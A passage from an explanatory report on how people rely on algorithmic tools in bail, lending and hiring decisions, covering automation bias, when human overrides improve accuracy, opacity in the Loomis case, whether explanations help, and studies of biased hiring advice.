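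Rates such as the 7% and Skitka's 65% can differ widely because they depend on what researchers count. In Skitka's experiment, students with the aid made errors on about half of the 12 events where it failed, but this was only 6.4% of all 100 events. An assessment that reports a rate of automation bias should therefore also report how often the tool was wrong.

Meta-analyses of AI aversion and appreciation mostly measure whether people prefer a human or a machine. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (*Psychological Bulletin*, 2025) explains the conflicting results by how capable people think the AI is and whether they think the task requires attention to the individual. MIT Sloan reports that the paper covers more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. Its co-author Jackson Lu says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people prefer AI only when they think that it is more capable than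 humans and that personal treatment is unnecessary.

Other reviews also find that preferences depend on the setting. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 participants in consumer research and found a mild average aversion of about a fifth of a standard deviation. They argue that the aversion is changing quickly and often comes from how researchers study it. *From Tools to Agents*, which combines results from more than 119,000 people, links acceptance to features such as the AI's capability. *In Praise of Computation* found that people making simple choices in diverse settings divided about equally between a human and an algorithm, but many moved towards the algorithm once they learned something about it.

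Judges in Kentucky moved towards the recommendations after the 2011 law, although Lu's account would predict aversion because a bail decision seems to call for attention to the individual. But the law had made one of the available decisions easier to defend, and the judges were not choosing whether a person or a machine should decide. Stated preferences are therefore a poor guide to how a judge will respond to a recommendation at work, and they cannot show whether her response improves the decision.

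### When a reviewer improves on the tool

A human reviewer improves on a tool if she corrects more errors than she introduces. Suppose the tool is right in a share *t* of yes-or-no cases. The reviewer overrides it in a share *o_r* of the cases where it is right and a share *o_w* of those where it is wrong. With only two possible answers, overriding a wrong recommendation always gives the right one. The final decision is therefore correct with probability:

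*t*(1 − *o_r*) + (1 − *t*)*o_w*

The first term covers correct recommendations that she leaves alone, and the second covers wrong ones that she corrects. Her decisions are more accurate than the tool's only if (1 − *t*)*o_w* is larger than *t* × *o_r*, that is, if *o_w*/*o_r* is larger than *t*/(1 − *t*).

If a tool is right 80% of the time and a reviewer overrides 10% of its correct recommendations and 30% of its wrong ones, then in 1,000 cases she corrects 60 of its 200 errors but reverses 80 of its 800 correct answers. Accuracy falls from 80% to 78%, even though she is three times as likely to override the tool when it is wrong. To improve on this tool's accuracy, she would have to be more than four times as likely.

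| Accuracy of the tool | How many times as likely overrides must be when the tool is wrong |
|---|---|
| 60% | more than 1.5 |
| 70% | more than 2.3 |
| 80% | more than 4 |
| 90% | more than 9 |
| 95% | more than 19 |

The requirement rises steeply because a more accurate tool leaves the reviewer fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to spoil. She improves accuracy only if more than half of her overrides are right. In the example, only 60 of her 140 overrides (43%) were right. A reviewer who overrides 10% of cases regardless of whether the tool is right would do worse still, reducing accuracy to 74%.

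Skitka's experiment roughly fits the formula, although the simulator offered more than two responses. The aid was right on 88% of events, so to improve on it, the students had to be more than 7.3 times as likely to override it when it failed as when it was right. They departed from it on 5.6% of the events where it was right and responded correctly on 47% of those where it failed, a ratio of 8.3. They were therefore correct on 88.7% of events, slightly more than the aid's 88%. Much more of the benefit came from having the aid than from having a person check it.

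A trial's conclusion can depend on what it compares. If the reviewer in the example is right 70% of the time on her own, giving her the tool raises her accuracy to 78%. In a trial that compared reviewers with and without the tool, this would look like a success. A trial that also tested the tool alone would show that it is right 80% of the time, so her overrides lowered accuracy by two percentage points.

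Accuracy also weights all mistakes equally. Suppose a bad release does three times as much harm as a needless detention. When a judge overrides recommendations to detain, more than 75% of her overrides must be right for total harm to fall. When she overrides recommendations to release, the threshold is 25%. She could therefore reduce both accuracy and harm by overriding only recommendations to release, if between 25% and 50% of those overrides were right.

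Courts and lenders would struggle to apply either test to their existing records, which lack the outcomes for people they detained or refused. An experiment using cases with known answers can measure both override rates, but those cases may be easier or harder than the ones people judge at work.

### The argument for vulnerability

The case for treating reliance as a vulnerability can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

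1. Deciders move towards the tool's verdict.
2. They move nearly as much when the verdict is wrong.
3. They do not notice this.
4. Whoever sets the tool therefore sets the outcomes.

The best objection to the opening premise is that people often should move toward the algorithm's verdict. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 136 studies in which algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average. Suppose a loan officer is right 70% of the time and a model 80%, and their errors are independent. The chance that the model is right and she is wrong is 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.24, and the chance of the reverse is 0.2 × 0.7, or 0.14, so the model is right in about 63% of their disagreements. She should follow it unless she has a specific reason to think the case is unusual.

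Checking also takes time. Ibrahim and colleagues draw on "resource-rational" accounts, which judge a person's choices in light of their limited time and attention. If a recruiter needs ten minutes to check a recommendation and the tool errs in one case out of 50, she spends more than eight hours for each error she finds, and might reasonably decide that checking isn't worth it. The applicant who loses a job because of an error might disagree, so a level of reliance sensible for the recruiter can still be too high for the people she judges.

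Suppose a tool recommends release or detention by coin flip, and the judge knows this. Without the tool, she would release 60% of defendants and be right 70% of the time. If she adopts the random verdict in one case out of ten and otherwise decides as before, she releases 64% of defendants with a recommendation for release and 54% of those with one for detention. Her accuracy falls to 68%. Because the verdict contains no evidence, none of the changes it causes in her decisions are justified, and each is a sign of vulnerability. The court's overall release rate would barely reveal the problem, since it falls only from 60% to 59%.

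The miscalculated sentencing guidelines discussed earlier are similar, because the mistakes contained no information about the offender. The judges' response shows that an official recommendation could influence them. But they presumably didn't know about the mistakes, so trusting the recommendation may still have been reasonable.

Researchers can also keep the evidence the same and change only its apparent source. Suppose two loan officers receive the same estimate of a 12% risk of default, one labelled as a colleague's and the other as a model's. If both officers know that the sources have equally good track records, they have no reason to weigh the estimates differently. If they know nothing about the track records, the label is some evidence, because models are often more accurate. Logg and colleagues' participants didn't know the track records, so the gap between weights of 0.45 and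 0.30 doesn't prove that they were irrational. Both groups would have done better to give the advice more weight.

Skitka's students responded correctly to 94% of the events where the aid was right and followed 65% of its wrong instructions, so the claim that people move nearly as much towards wrong verdicts as towards right ones is only partly true of them. The gauges had some effect on the students, but should have had much more, because the students knew the gauges were always accurate.

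Most decision-makers have no such way to judge whether a given verdict is right. A loan officer who sees only the data the model used may be unable to tell its good scores from its bad ones, and then the best she can do is treat them alike. That is a fault in her judgement only if she has information that could distinguish them. Otherwise the weakness lies in a process that relies on her to catch errors she cannot detect.

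The main evidence that people do not notice their reliance comes from pilots. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of fire to check. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, then stated on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots also tended to remember cues they would have expected but that had not been present. Because these memories were collected after the flight, they do not show whether the pilots misjudged the evidence at the time or filled in the gaps later.

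Other people may rely on an automated tool deliberately. Two judges might each follow a tool in 95 of 100 cases, one because she has good reason to think it is more accurate than she is, and the other because she wants protection from blame if a released defendant commits an offence. Their records would look the same. But if both learned that the tool had become less accurate, the first would override it more often, while the second would keep following it as long as it protected her. If critics stopped blaming judges for overrides that turned out badly, only the second would have a new reason to override.

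The second judge is vulnerable under the definition used here, because the verdict affects her decisions for reasons unrelated to its value as evidence. A warning about automation bias would not help her, since she has made no mistake about the tool. It might help to hold her responsible for following bad recommendations as well as for overriding good ones. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But the researchers' attempt to make pilots accountable had no significant effect, so the more careful pilots may already have felt more accountable.

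Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion is too strong, because a recommendation can influence decisions without controlling them. By Albright's figures, Kentucky judges still overrode the recommendation for release without money bail in about half of the cases it covered, and the law's effects later faded.

A tool that changes only five decisions in every 100 still changes 1,000 out of 20,000, and whoever sets its threshold can push most of those changes in the same direction. This may be legitimate when a legislature does it openly, as in Kentucky. It is harder to defend when a supplier changes the threshold without telling the tool's users, because they have no reason to check its recommendations more carefully.

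## Opacity and whether explanations improve judgement

A tool is opaque when the decider or the person being judged cannot see how it reached its verdict. The applicant who asked SCHUFA to explain a credit score faced this problem. Experiments give only limited support to the obvious remedy, which is to explain each verdict in the hope that deciders will notice the bad ones.

### Three sources of opacity

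*How the machine thinks. Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms*, an article on systems such as credit scoring and spam filters, distinguishes three sources of opacity. A company or government may keep a tool's workings secret, people may lack the technical knowledge to follow them, or the model may be too complex for anyone to follow. Disclosure removes secrecy, and training or expert help can make up for missing knowledge, but neither makes a complex model simple. The table applies these categories to three tools.

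| Tool | Secrecy | Lack of technical knowledge | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment (PSA) | None | Slight, as scoring takes only addition | None |
| COMPAS, a commercial risk score | The developer keeps the weights secret | Likely among judges and defendants | Hard to judge while the weights are secret |
| Language model that rejects a job applicant and writes a reason | Common in commercial models | Likely among recruiters and applicants | High, even for its developers |

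The 21-year-old in the bail example could work out his own PSA points, but he couldn't tell from the arithmetic whether a pending charge deserves three points or two. Answering that question would take data on how released defendants behaved.

The best-known case on secret scores, the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), concerned sentencing rather than bail. Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, but denied prosecutors' claim that he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores, which rate the risk of reoffending from one to ten. He scored high on all three scales, and the judge mentioned the scores when he refused probation. Loomis argued that he could not challenge their accuracy because COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, treated the weights used to calculate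 them as a trade secret.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's argument. He had received the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record, and could have pointed out any wrong answer. Checking the answers protects a defendant against errors in the facts, but not against a formula that gives those facts the wrong weight. The court let judges consider COMPAS, but not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required a written warning that the weights were secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had questioned whether it rated too many minority offenders as high risk. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

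The court also struggled to find out how COMPAS worked. In a concurring opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers and that "few answers were available". Northpointe had offered to file a brief about the tool, but the court refused it over her dissent. She also cited a study in which a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests performed as well as COMPAS. If that result holds generally, courts could avoid secret tools without losing accuracy.

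The sentencing judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores, and the higher court accepted this. His statement is weak evidence, because people may not notice their own reliance, as with the pilots and the false fire warning. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it. This distinction is hard to enforce, because if considering the score changes the sentence at all, the judge has relied on it in the sense used here.

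When a language model explains a judgement, the explanation is another output of the same model, and the user can't see how the model produced either one. The explanation can still make the model seem more transparent than COMPAS. For example, a recruiter who reads that an applicant "has never managed a team" may think she knows why the model rejected him.

### The argument that explanations cure over-reliance

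For an explanation to cure over-reliance, it must be faithful, meaning that it describes what determined the verdict. The decider must also read it, be able to tell from it whether the verdict is wrong, and act on what she notices. If a tool makes 100 errors and each of these four steps succeeds in 80% of the cases that reach it, explanations would lead her to correct only about 41 of them (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

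**Faithfulness.** A points score can be explained by showing the calculation, but with a language model, somebody has to test whether the stated reason mattered. An employer could take the résumés of applicants whose stated reason for rejection was that they had never managed a team, add that experience and run the model again. If it still rejected nearly all of them, the missing experience had not been decisive.

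Readers cannot tell how strong the case for a prediction is from the tone of its explanation. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-4o make predictions about people and explain them in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive terms. The predictions were the same under all three instructions for 56 of 58 people in one dataset and 55 of 58 in the other, so how convincing the explanations sounded depended largely on the instruction. The explanations may still have accurately reflected how the model reached its predictions, but a reader could not have judged that from how confident they sounded.

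At 240 words a minute, the recruiter with 72 seconds per application would spend 25 of them reading a 100-word reason, and she would then have to check it. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A vague reason such as "poor overall fit" would not make checking any faster. But if an explanation pointed the recruiter to the right line of the résumé and cut each check from ten minutes to one, finding an error in a tool that is wrong once in 50 cases would take her 50 minutes on average instead of more than eight hours.

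Seeing how a model works can make its errors harder to catch. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. In the first, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups, one of which had no model. The other four used a model with either two or eight factors, and saw either its full formula or only its predictions. The predictions were the same in all four groups, so only the presentation varied.

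People who saw the formula of the two-factor model were best at guessing what it would predict, which suggests that they understood it. They did not follow its predictions significantly more closely than others did, although the model was more accurate than they were. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. People who could see a formula corrected these errors less than people who could not.

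The researchers suspected that the formula had distracted people from the unusual apartments. In the fourth experiment, they added a note pointing out the odd combination of rooms, and the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. A short warning about an unusual case may therefore help more than a full account of the model.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found a problem with earlier evidence in favour of explanations. People given explained recommendations were often more accurate than people working alone, but less accurate than the AI alone. In a study of loan defaults, for example, people with the AI closed 68% of the gap between their unaided performance and the model's. When the AI is much better than people, anything that makes them agree with it more will look helpful, whether or not it helps them spot its errors.

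Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. In their experiments, 1,626 people judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence level. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a written argument for the logic questions. In every condition with the AI, people did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations produced no significant further gain. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

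A judge may notice that an explanation is bad and still follow the recommendation because doing so protects her from blame. Most of these experiments can't distinguish this from a failure to notice, because they record only the final answer. Their volunteers also face no blame for mistakes such as mispricing an apartment. Explanations may therefore improve decisions less in court than in experiments.

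### Written reasons from language models

Marusich and colleagues tested whether the reasons GPT-4o gave for its predictions improved people's decisions. They gave 320 online participants a table of facts about a person and asked them to predict either whether the person's income was above a threshold or whether the person would pass a course. GPT-4o was right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases. Some participants saw only its prediction, and others also saw one of three kinds of reason for it.

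Neutral reasons significantly increased how often people followed the model, but no kind of reason significantly changed their accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, reasons increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. Reasons meant to be extremely persuasive slowed people's decisions and did not increase reliance further, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

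Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They had 80 people each answer ten LSAT questions with help from ChatGPT-5, and chose the questions so that it was right on 60% of them.

| What people saw | Followed the AI when it was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
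| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Prediction and an expert's reasons | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Prediction and the language model's reasons | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only people who read the language model's reasons were more accurate than the AI alone. They were 4.4 times as likely to correct the AI when it was wrong as to depart from it when it was right (47.5% against 10.8%), well above the ratio of 1.5 needed to improve on a tool of this accuracy. For people who saw only the prediction, the ratio was 0.7. But each group had just 20 people, and even the best group left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

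The benefit did not carry over to visual puzzles, in which 100 people had to find the missing part of a pattern. Those who read a language model's reasons corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, while those who saw probabilities corrected 37.5%. The differences between groups could have been due to chance, and the two groups worked with different AI models.

The results probably differ because people could check some reasons more easily than others. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare the AI's argument with the text and look for a faulty step. A prediction that a borrower will default can be wrong even when the reasoning has no faulty step. The borrower may have changed jobs twice in two years, and that may raise his risk, but he may still repay. Hiring, lending and bail tools mostly make predictions of this kind, so Marusich and colleagues' experiment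 is the better guide to them. Written reasons could still help a loan officer catch a factual mistake, such as a debt that belongs to somebody else, but neither experiment tested that.

Ibrahim and colleagues warn that people can also mistake polished writing for reliable content. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites evidence that people notice inconsistent answers from a language model more readily than incorrect ones. A recruiter might therefore catch a model that contradicts itself but miss one that repeats the same error.

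It is unclear how far these findings apply to professionals. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on judging tutors' responses, explanations helped people modestly, but in most conditions people were still less accurate than the AI alone, which was right 80% of the time. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, examined 37 studies and found contradictory results on both explanations and automation bias. They attribute this partly to researchers testing too few of the tools' intended users. They also report that experts depend less on explanations of individual recommendations, because experts can often judge from the underlying data.

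### Deciding before seeing the advice

Explanations are meant to help people understand a tool. *Show me the evidence* (2026) contrasts them with measures that encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves. One such measure is cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick agreement, for instance by making a loan officer record her own decision before she sees the score. *Trusting the Tool* says cognitive forcing reduces over-reliance, citing an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite that experiment as finding that people less inclined to effortful thinking over-rely more.

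The apartment experiments offer some support. In the third, people estimated each price before seeing the model's prediction, and those who saw the formula corrected the model's errors better than those who saw it in the first two experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people noticed the odd apartments before the formula could overwhelm them. The comparison is between separate experiments, so something else may have caused the improvement.

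The main drawback is the time required. If the recruiter needs three minutes to form her own view of an application, 400 applications will take her 20 hours instead of one eight-hour day. Her employer could limit the requirement to a random sample of applications, but the requirement would then protect only the applicants in that sample. Users may also resist the extra work. Ziadeh and Knoche report that overloaded people either follow the AI to save effort or avoid using it. A recruiter in a hurry could enter a careless first answer to reach the ranking.

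Deciding first may also make people too attached to their own answer. In another of Cohen and colleagues' studies, 27 people solved visual puzzles, then saw an AI's answer and finally an explanation, and could change their answer each time. The researchers told them the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to only 49.8% after they saw its answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation, although their confidence had increased. The more confident people had been at first, the less likely they were to adopt a conflicting answer from the AI. Everyone in the study decided first, so it can't show how much deciding first contributed to this under-reliance.

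### What opacity adds

People over-rely on transparent tools too, as the apartment experiments show, so publishing a tool's weights will not prevent over-reliance. Opacity creates a separate problem because the decider cannot tell which facts the verdict already takes into account, and may count the same fact twice.

Suppose a judge puts a man's risk of reoffending at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, before she considers his violations of an earlier probation. She thinks the violations triple the odds, which raises her estimate to 50%. She then sees a high risk score. If the score is high only because of the same violations, it should not change her estimate. If she treats it as new evidence and triples the odds again, her estimate will rise to 75%.

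Something like this may have happened to Loomis. The judge cited both his history on supervision and his risk scores as grounds for refusing probation. But the COMPAS report listed his returns to custody while on parole and his arrests while on probation. Without the weights, neither Loomis nor the judge could tell how much of the score came from that history. A judge using the PSA can see how much a missed court date has already added to the score.

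A recruiter using a language model can't make the same check. If the model's written reason doesn't mention an applicant's career gap, the gap may still have lowered his rating, and she may mark him down for it again.

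## Taking over the tool's bias in hiring

A recruiter who follows a tool's advice may adopt a preference unrelated to the job, such as one for White applicants. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) measured how far people do this by giving 528 online participants in the United States simulated AI advice with a known racial bias.

For each of four jobs, participants had four minutes to read a short description and five résumés and pick three people to interview. Four of the candidates were men with suitable experience. Two of them were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. Names and affiliations, such as treasurer of a student association, signalled race. The fifth candidate's résumé was written for a different job, so choosing him or her suggested that the participant wasn't paying attention.

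Anyone who picks three of the four suitable candidates must take both from one group and one from the other. The researchers recorded how often participants took both White candidates. They discarded scenarios in which a participant chose the unsuitable candidate (15%) and others in which the advice contained an error, which left 1,526 scenarios.

The first scenario came without advice, and the other three with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased advice in random order. Neutral advice recommended one White and one non-White candidate. Severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. To set a realistic level for moderate bias, the researchers had three language models rank résumés against job descriptions and looked at the top 10%. For high-status jobs, the models favored White candidates over Black ones 84% of the time, over Asian ones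 77% and over Hispanic ones 61%. The researchers also reversed these rates to create a moderate bias against White candidates.

The table shows the estimated chance that a participant favoured the White candidates. High-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner, paid $110,000 to $135,000 a year, and low-status jobs, such as housekeeper, paid $30,000 to $35,000.

| Advice | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
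|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 9% | 14% |

When the advice was moderately biased, participants favoured White candidates about as often as it did. Some of the smaller gaps, such as the one between 54% and 70% for low-status jobs, could be due to chance. The effects of severe bias were too large to be explained by chance.

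Having a low opinion of the advice did little to protect participants from its bias. Those who rated it as poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when it was severely biased against those candidates. Those who called the advice unimportant changed their choices by only 4% on average when severe bias matched the stereotype linking White people with high-status jobs, but by 49.3% when it contradicted the stereotype. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people recognise a bias more easily when it fits a familiar stereotype. But participants gave these ratings after making their choices, so some may have called the advice unimportant because they had just ignored it.

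### Choosing between equals

The researchers had forty other people rate eight work histories for each job, then used the four with the closest ratings so that the suitable candidates would be as similar in quality as possible. The four were well matched for 12 of the 16 jobs and poorly matched for only one, home health aide. When a participant followed the biased advice, an employer would have lost little or nothing in candidate quality. Hardly any single recommendation was wrong on merit, and a participant who couldn't tell four good candidates apart had no better information than the advice, so following it was seldom over-reliance.

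Participants would also have struggled to detect the bias. Each saw only one set of severely biased advice, and a tool that picked two of the four candidates at random would choose both White candidates one time in six. A recruiter who screens hundreds of applications has more chances to notice a pattern. Wilson and colleagues cite *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024), in which 260 people saw advice that favoured either German or Turkish candidates and relied on it less when they noticed the bias.

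The résumé experiment therefore shows that a tool's advice can determine who gets an interview when the candidates' qualifications don't settle the choice. It doesn't show whether people would pass over a clearly better candidate, because the tool never recommended the unsuitable one. Testing that would require having the tool recommend a weak candidate over a strong one.

A biased tie-break is still serious for applicants. Without advice, each of the four suitable candidates for a high-status job had about a 75% chance of an interview, since three of them got one. When the advice was severely biased in favour of White candidates, the chance rose to 95% for each suitable White candidate and fell to 55% for each of the others. The drop would be larger if there were fewer places. If two equal applicants competed for one place and the recruiter followed biased advice 90% of the time, the disfavoured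 applicant would have a 10% chance instead of 50%.

Press coverage made the result sound more general than it is. TechRepublic's headline was *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, and HR Dive also wrote of "human recruiters". The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and they most often reported having a small amount of experience hiring or managing staff. The 90% comes from the severe condition, in which the tool recommended every White candidate and nobody else. The 75% under moderate bias is a better guide to real tools, at least those that resemble the three models the researchers tested.

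The participants in Wilson and colleagues' study may not have been typical of recruiters in how they chose without advice, either. They chose White and other candidates about equally often, whereas a field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) found that résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. A biased tool would change decisions less where recruiters already shared its bias, and a tool with the opposite bias might partly offset theirs.

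People sometimes move away from a tool's recommendation. In a German experiment reported in *Applying XAI to an AI-based system for candidate management*, participants who received no advice chose many candidates of foreign origin. Participants were less likely to choose such a candidate when the AI recommended that person, which the researchers attribute to algorithm aversion. The recommendations would have helped these candidates if participants had simply adopted the tool's preferences.

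### Recruiters with better and worse tools

Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022), in *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, found that professional recruiters said they trusted a human expert more than an algorithm, but relied on the algorithm's recommendations even when these were inconsistent.

Measuring whether relying on a tool improves or damages hiring decisions requires knowing which applicants are good. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua built job applications from an international survey that had tested adults' mathematical skills, so he knew how skilled each applicant was. He hired 181 freelance recruiters to decide whom to interview for a software engineering job, based only on mathematical ability. He paid them their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

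Each recruiter reviewed 44 applications. The first 12 were practice, with feedback after each decision, and the results come from the other 32. Dell'Acqua randomly gave recruiters either no tool or one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or almost always, and told them how accurate their tool was. The figures in the table combine the average for recruiters without a tool with his estimates of each tool's effect.

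| Tool | Agreed with the tool | Correct decisions | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Over 99% accurate | 85% | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

Dell'Acqua concludes that a better tool can lead to worse decisions because people stop paying attention. He shows how with a mathematical model. Suppose that checking an application always reveals the right answer, but takes effort that the recruiter values at a tenth of a correct decision. She will check whenever following the tool gives her less than a 90% chance of being right, and otherwise accept its answer. She therefore checks everything and makes no mistakes with a useless tool, but checks nothing and is wrong 5% of the time with a tool that always leaves her 95% sure.

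The experiment supports the claim about attention. Recruiters with the 75% tool spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% tool, a difference too large to put down to chance. The evidence that they made better decisions is much weaker. Even if the two tools had the same effect, a gap as large as that between 75.4% and 74.4% would appear about half the time. The worse tool's advantage was borderline statistically significant on a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence.

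Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, raises the more basic objection that the 85% tool would have been right 85% of the time if the recruiters had never overridden it. They overrode it in about 260 of every 1,000 applications and made 106 fewer correct decisions than the tool would have made alone. About 77 of those overrides must therefore have corrected an error, and the other 183 must have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Only 30% of the overrides were right, and a reviewer improves on a tool only if more than half are right. With the 75% tool, about half were right, so the recruiters spent extra time to do roughly as well as the tool would have done alone.

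The recruiters with the 85% tool therefore relied on it too much in some cases and too little in others. They left about 73 of its 150 errors in place, and they reversed many more correct answers than wrong ones. Closer attention might have helped them, but always accepting the tool's answers would have helped more. Dell'Acqua's model assumes that a recruiter who makes an effort always finds the right answer. He argues that the tension between the tool's quality and the recruiter's effort would remain even if effort only made her more accurate. But an employer gains less from using a worse tool to encourage effort when that effort achieves less, and unaided recruiters in the experiment were right only 72% of the time.

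Collins also doubts that the difference between the two tools would appear if the experiment were repeated. Recruiters with the 85% tool read that it had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while those with the 75% tool read that it had performed "well" and made "some" mistakes. The wording could have affected how hard they worked. If it did, an employer could keep people alert by describing the tool more cautiously instead of using a worse one.

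The task was narrower than most hiring. The recruiters judged one skill from the kind of data that the tools also used, so they were unlikely to have information that the tools lacked. In real hiring, a manager meets the applicants and may learn things that tests don't record.

### Overriding with private information

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied managers who could use such private information. They followed 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work. The test covered personality, computer skills, cognitive skills and how applicants would handle work situations. An algorithm then rated each applicant green (high potential), yellow (moderate) or red (low). The firms encouraged managers to use the ratings but did not require them to.

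The study judged hires by how long they stayed. The typical worker left after 99 days and spent the first several weeks in paid training, so early departures were expensive. The ratings helped predict how long workers would stay. Among workers who had left by the end of the study, those rated green had stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red. After firms introduced the test, the people they hired also stayed longer.

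Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception when a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went without a job, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one did. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even when the applicant pools had similar test scores. If managers had made exceptions only because they knew something useful that the test had missed, those hires should have stayed longer. In the firms that recorded output per hour, managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive workers either, so they don't seem to have accepted shorter stays in exchange for higher output.

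Hoffman and colleagues compared managers but did not assign any of them to use more or less discretion. A manager might have made many exceptions because her green applicants were weak in ways the test couldn't detect. The data also don't include job offers. If a green applicant turned down an offer and the manager then hired a yellow one, she would appear to have overruled the test even though she had tried to follow it. The researchers ran checks to limit both problems but could not remove them entirely.

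The result is also an average, so managers may have made some good exceptions, even though the bad ones outweighed them. The study can't identify which individual exceptions were mistakes, because nobody can observe how long the rejected green applicants would have stayed. But the result does make it hard to defend overrides just by saying that managers know their applicants better than a test does.

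Recruiters might most expect to outperform software when judging interviews. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) had professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool independently score the same interviews for *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a Monash University working paper. The applicants applied for real jobs as programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States, and recorded their answers without a live interviewer. The researchers looked at the applicants' careers a year later.

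The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting whether applicants had found a job, whether they were employed and how senior they were 12 months later. The recruiters' scores, and how well they predicted later success, varied with the time of day. Recruiters also tended to score later answers much like the first, and to give everyone similar marks, which made it harder to tell applicants apart.

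The share of women on the tool's shortlist was also over 10 percentage points higher than among the recruiters' choices, and the share of applicants from underrepresented racial groups (everyone except White and Asian applicants) was over 7 points higher. A recruiter who overrode the tool in favour of her own scores would have tended to remove the people human oversight is often supposed to protect. The language models in the résumé experiment, however, tended to favour White candidates, so an employer can't tell which way a tool is biased without measuring it.

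The recruiters in the study did not see the AI's scores, so it compares a person alone with a tool alone and does not directly test reliance. Success a year later also partly reflects which applicants other employers chose. If some of those employers used similar software, that software would have helped to produce the outcomes the AI seemed to predict. This is a real possibility, because over 60% of Fortune 100 companies used the researchers' platform. The careers data also don't show how well anyone would have done the job they applied for.

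Some applicants had dropped out before anyone scored them. Asking for a recorded interview reduced the share of applicants who continued by 45 percentage points, compared with 17 points for a live online interview. Many of the most qualified applicants gave up, and women were 5.1 points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview. An employer could therefore lose part of what it gains from better scoring because of the way it collects answers.

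### Warnings, responsibility and bias training

Employers who want recruiters to check a tool more carefully often begin by telling them to. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of telling them. Its 93 participants, 90% of them students, acted as human resources staff. They used a dashboard that rated ten applicants for each of two management jobs, and had up to ten minutes per job to choose the best five.

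The researchers planted three errors in each set of ratings. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification, and underrated a third because it did not recognise the applicant's "Magister" degree. Participants could find the errors only by opening the applicants' detailed profiles.

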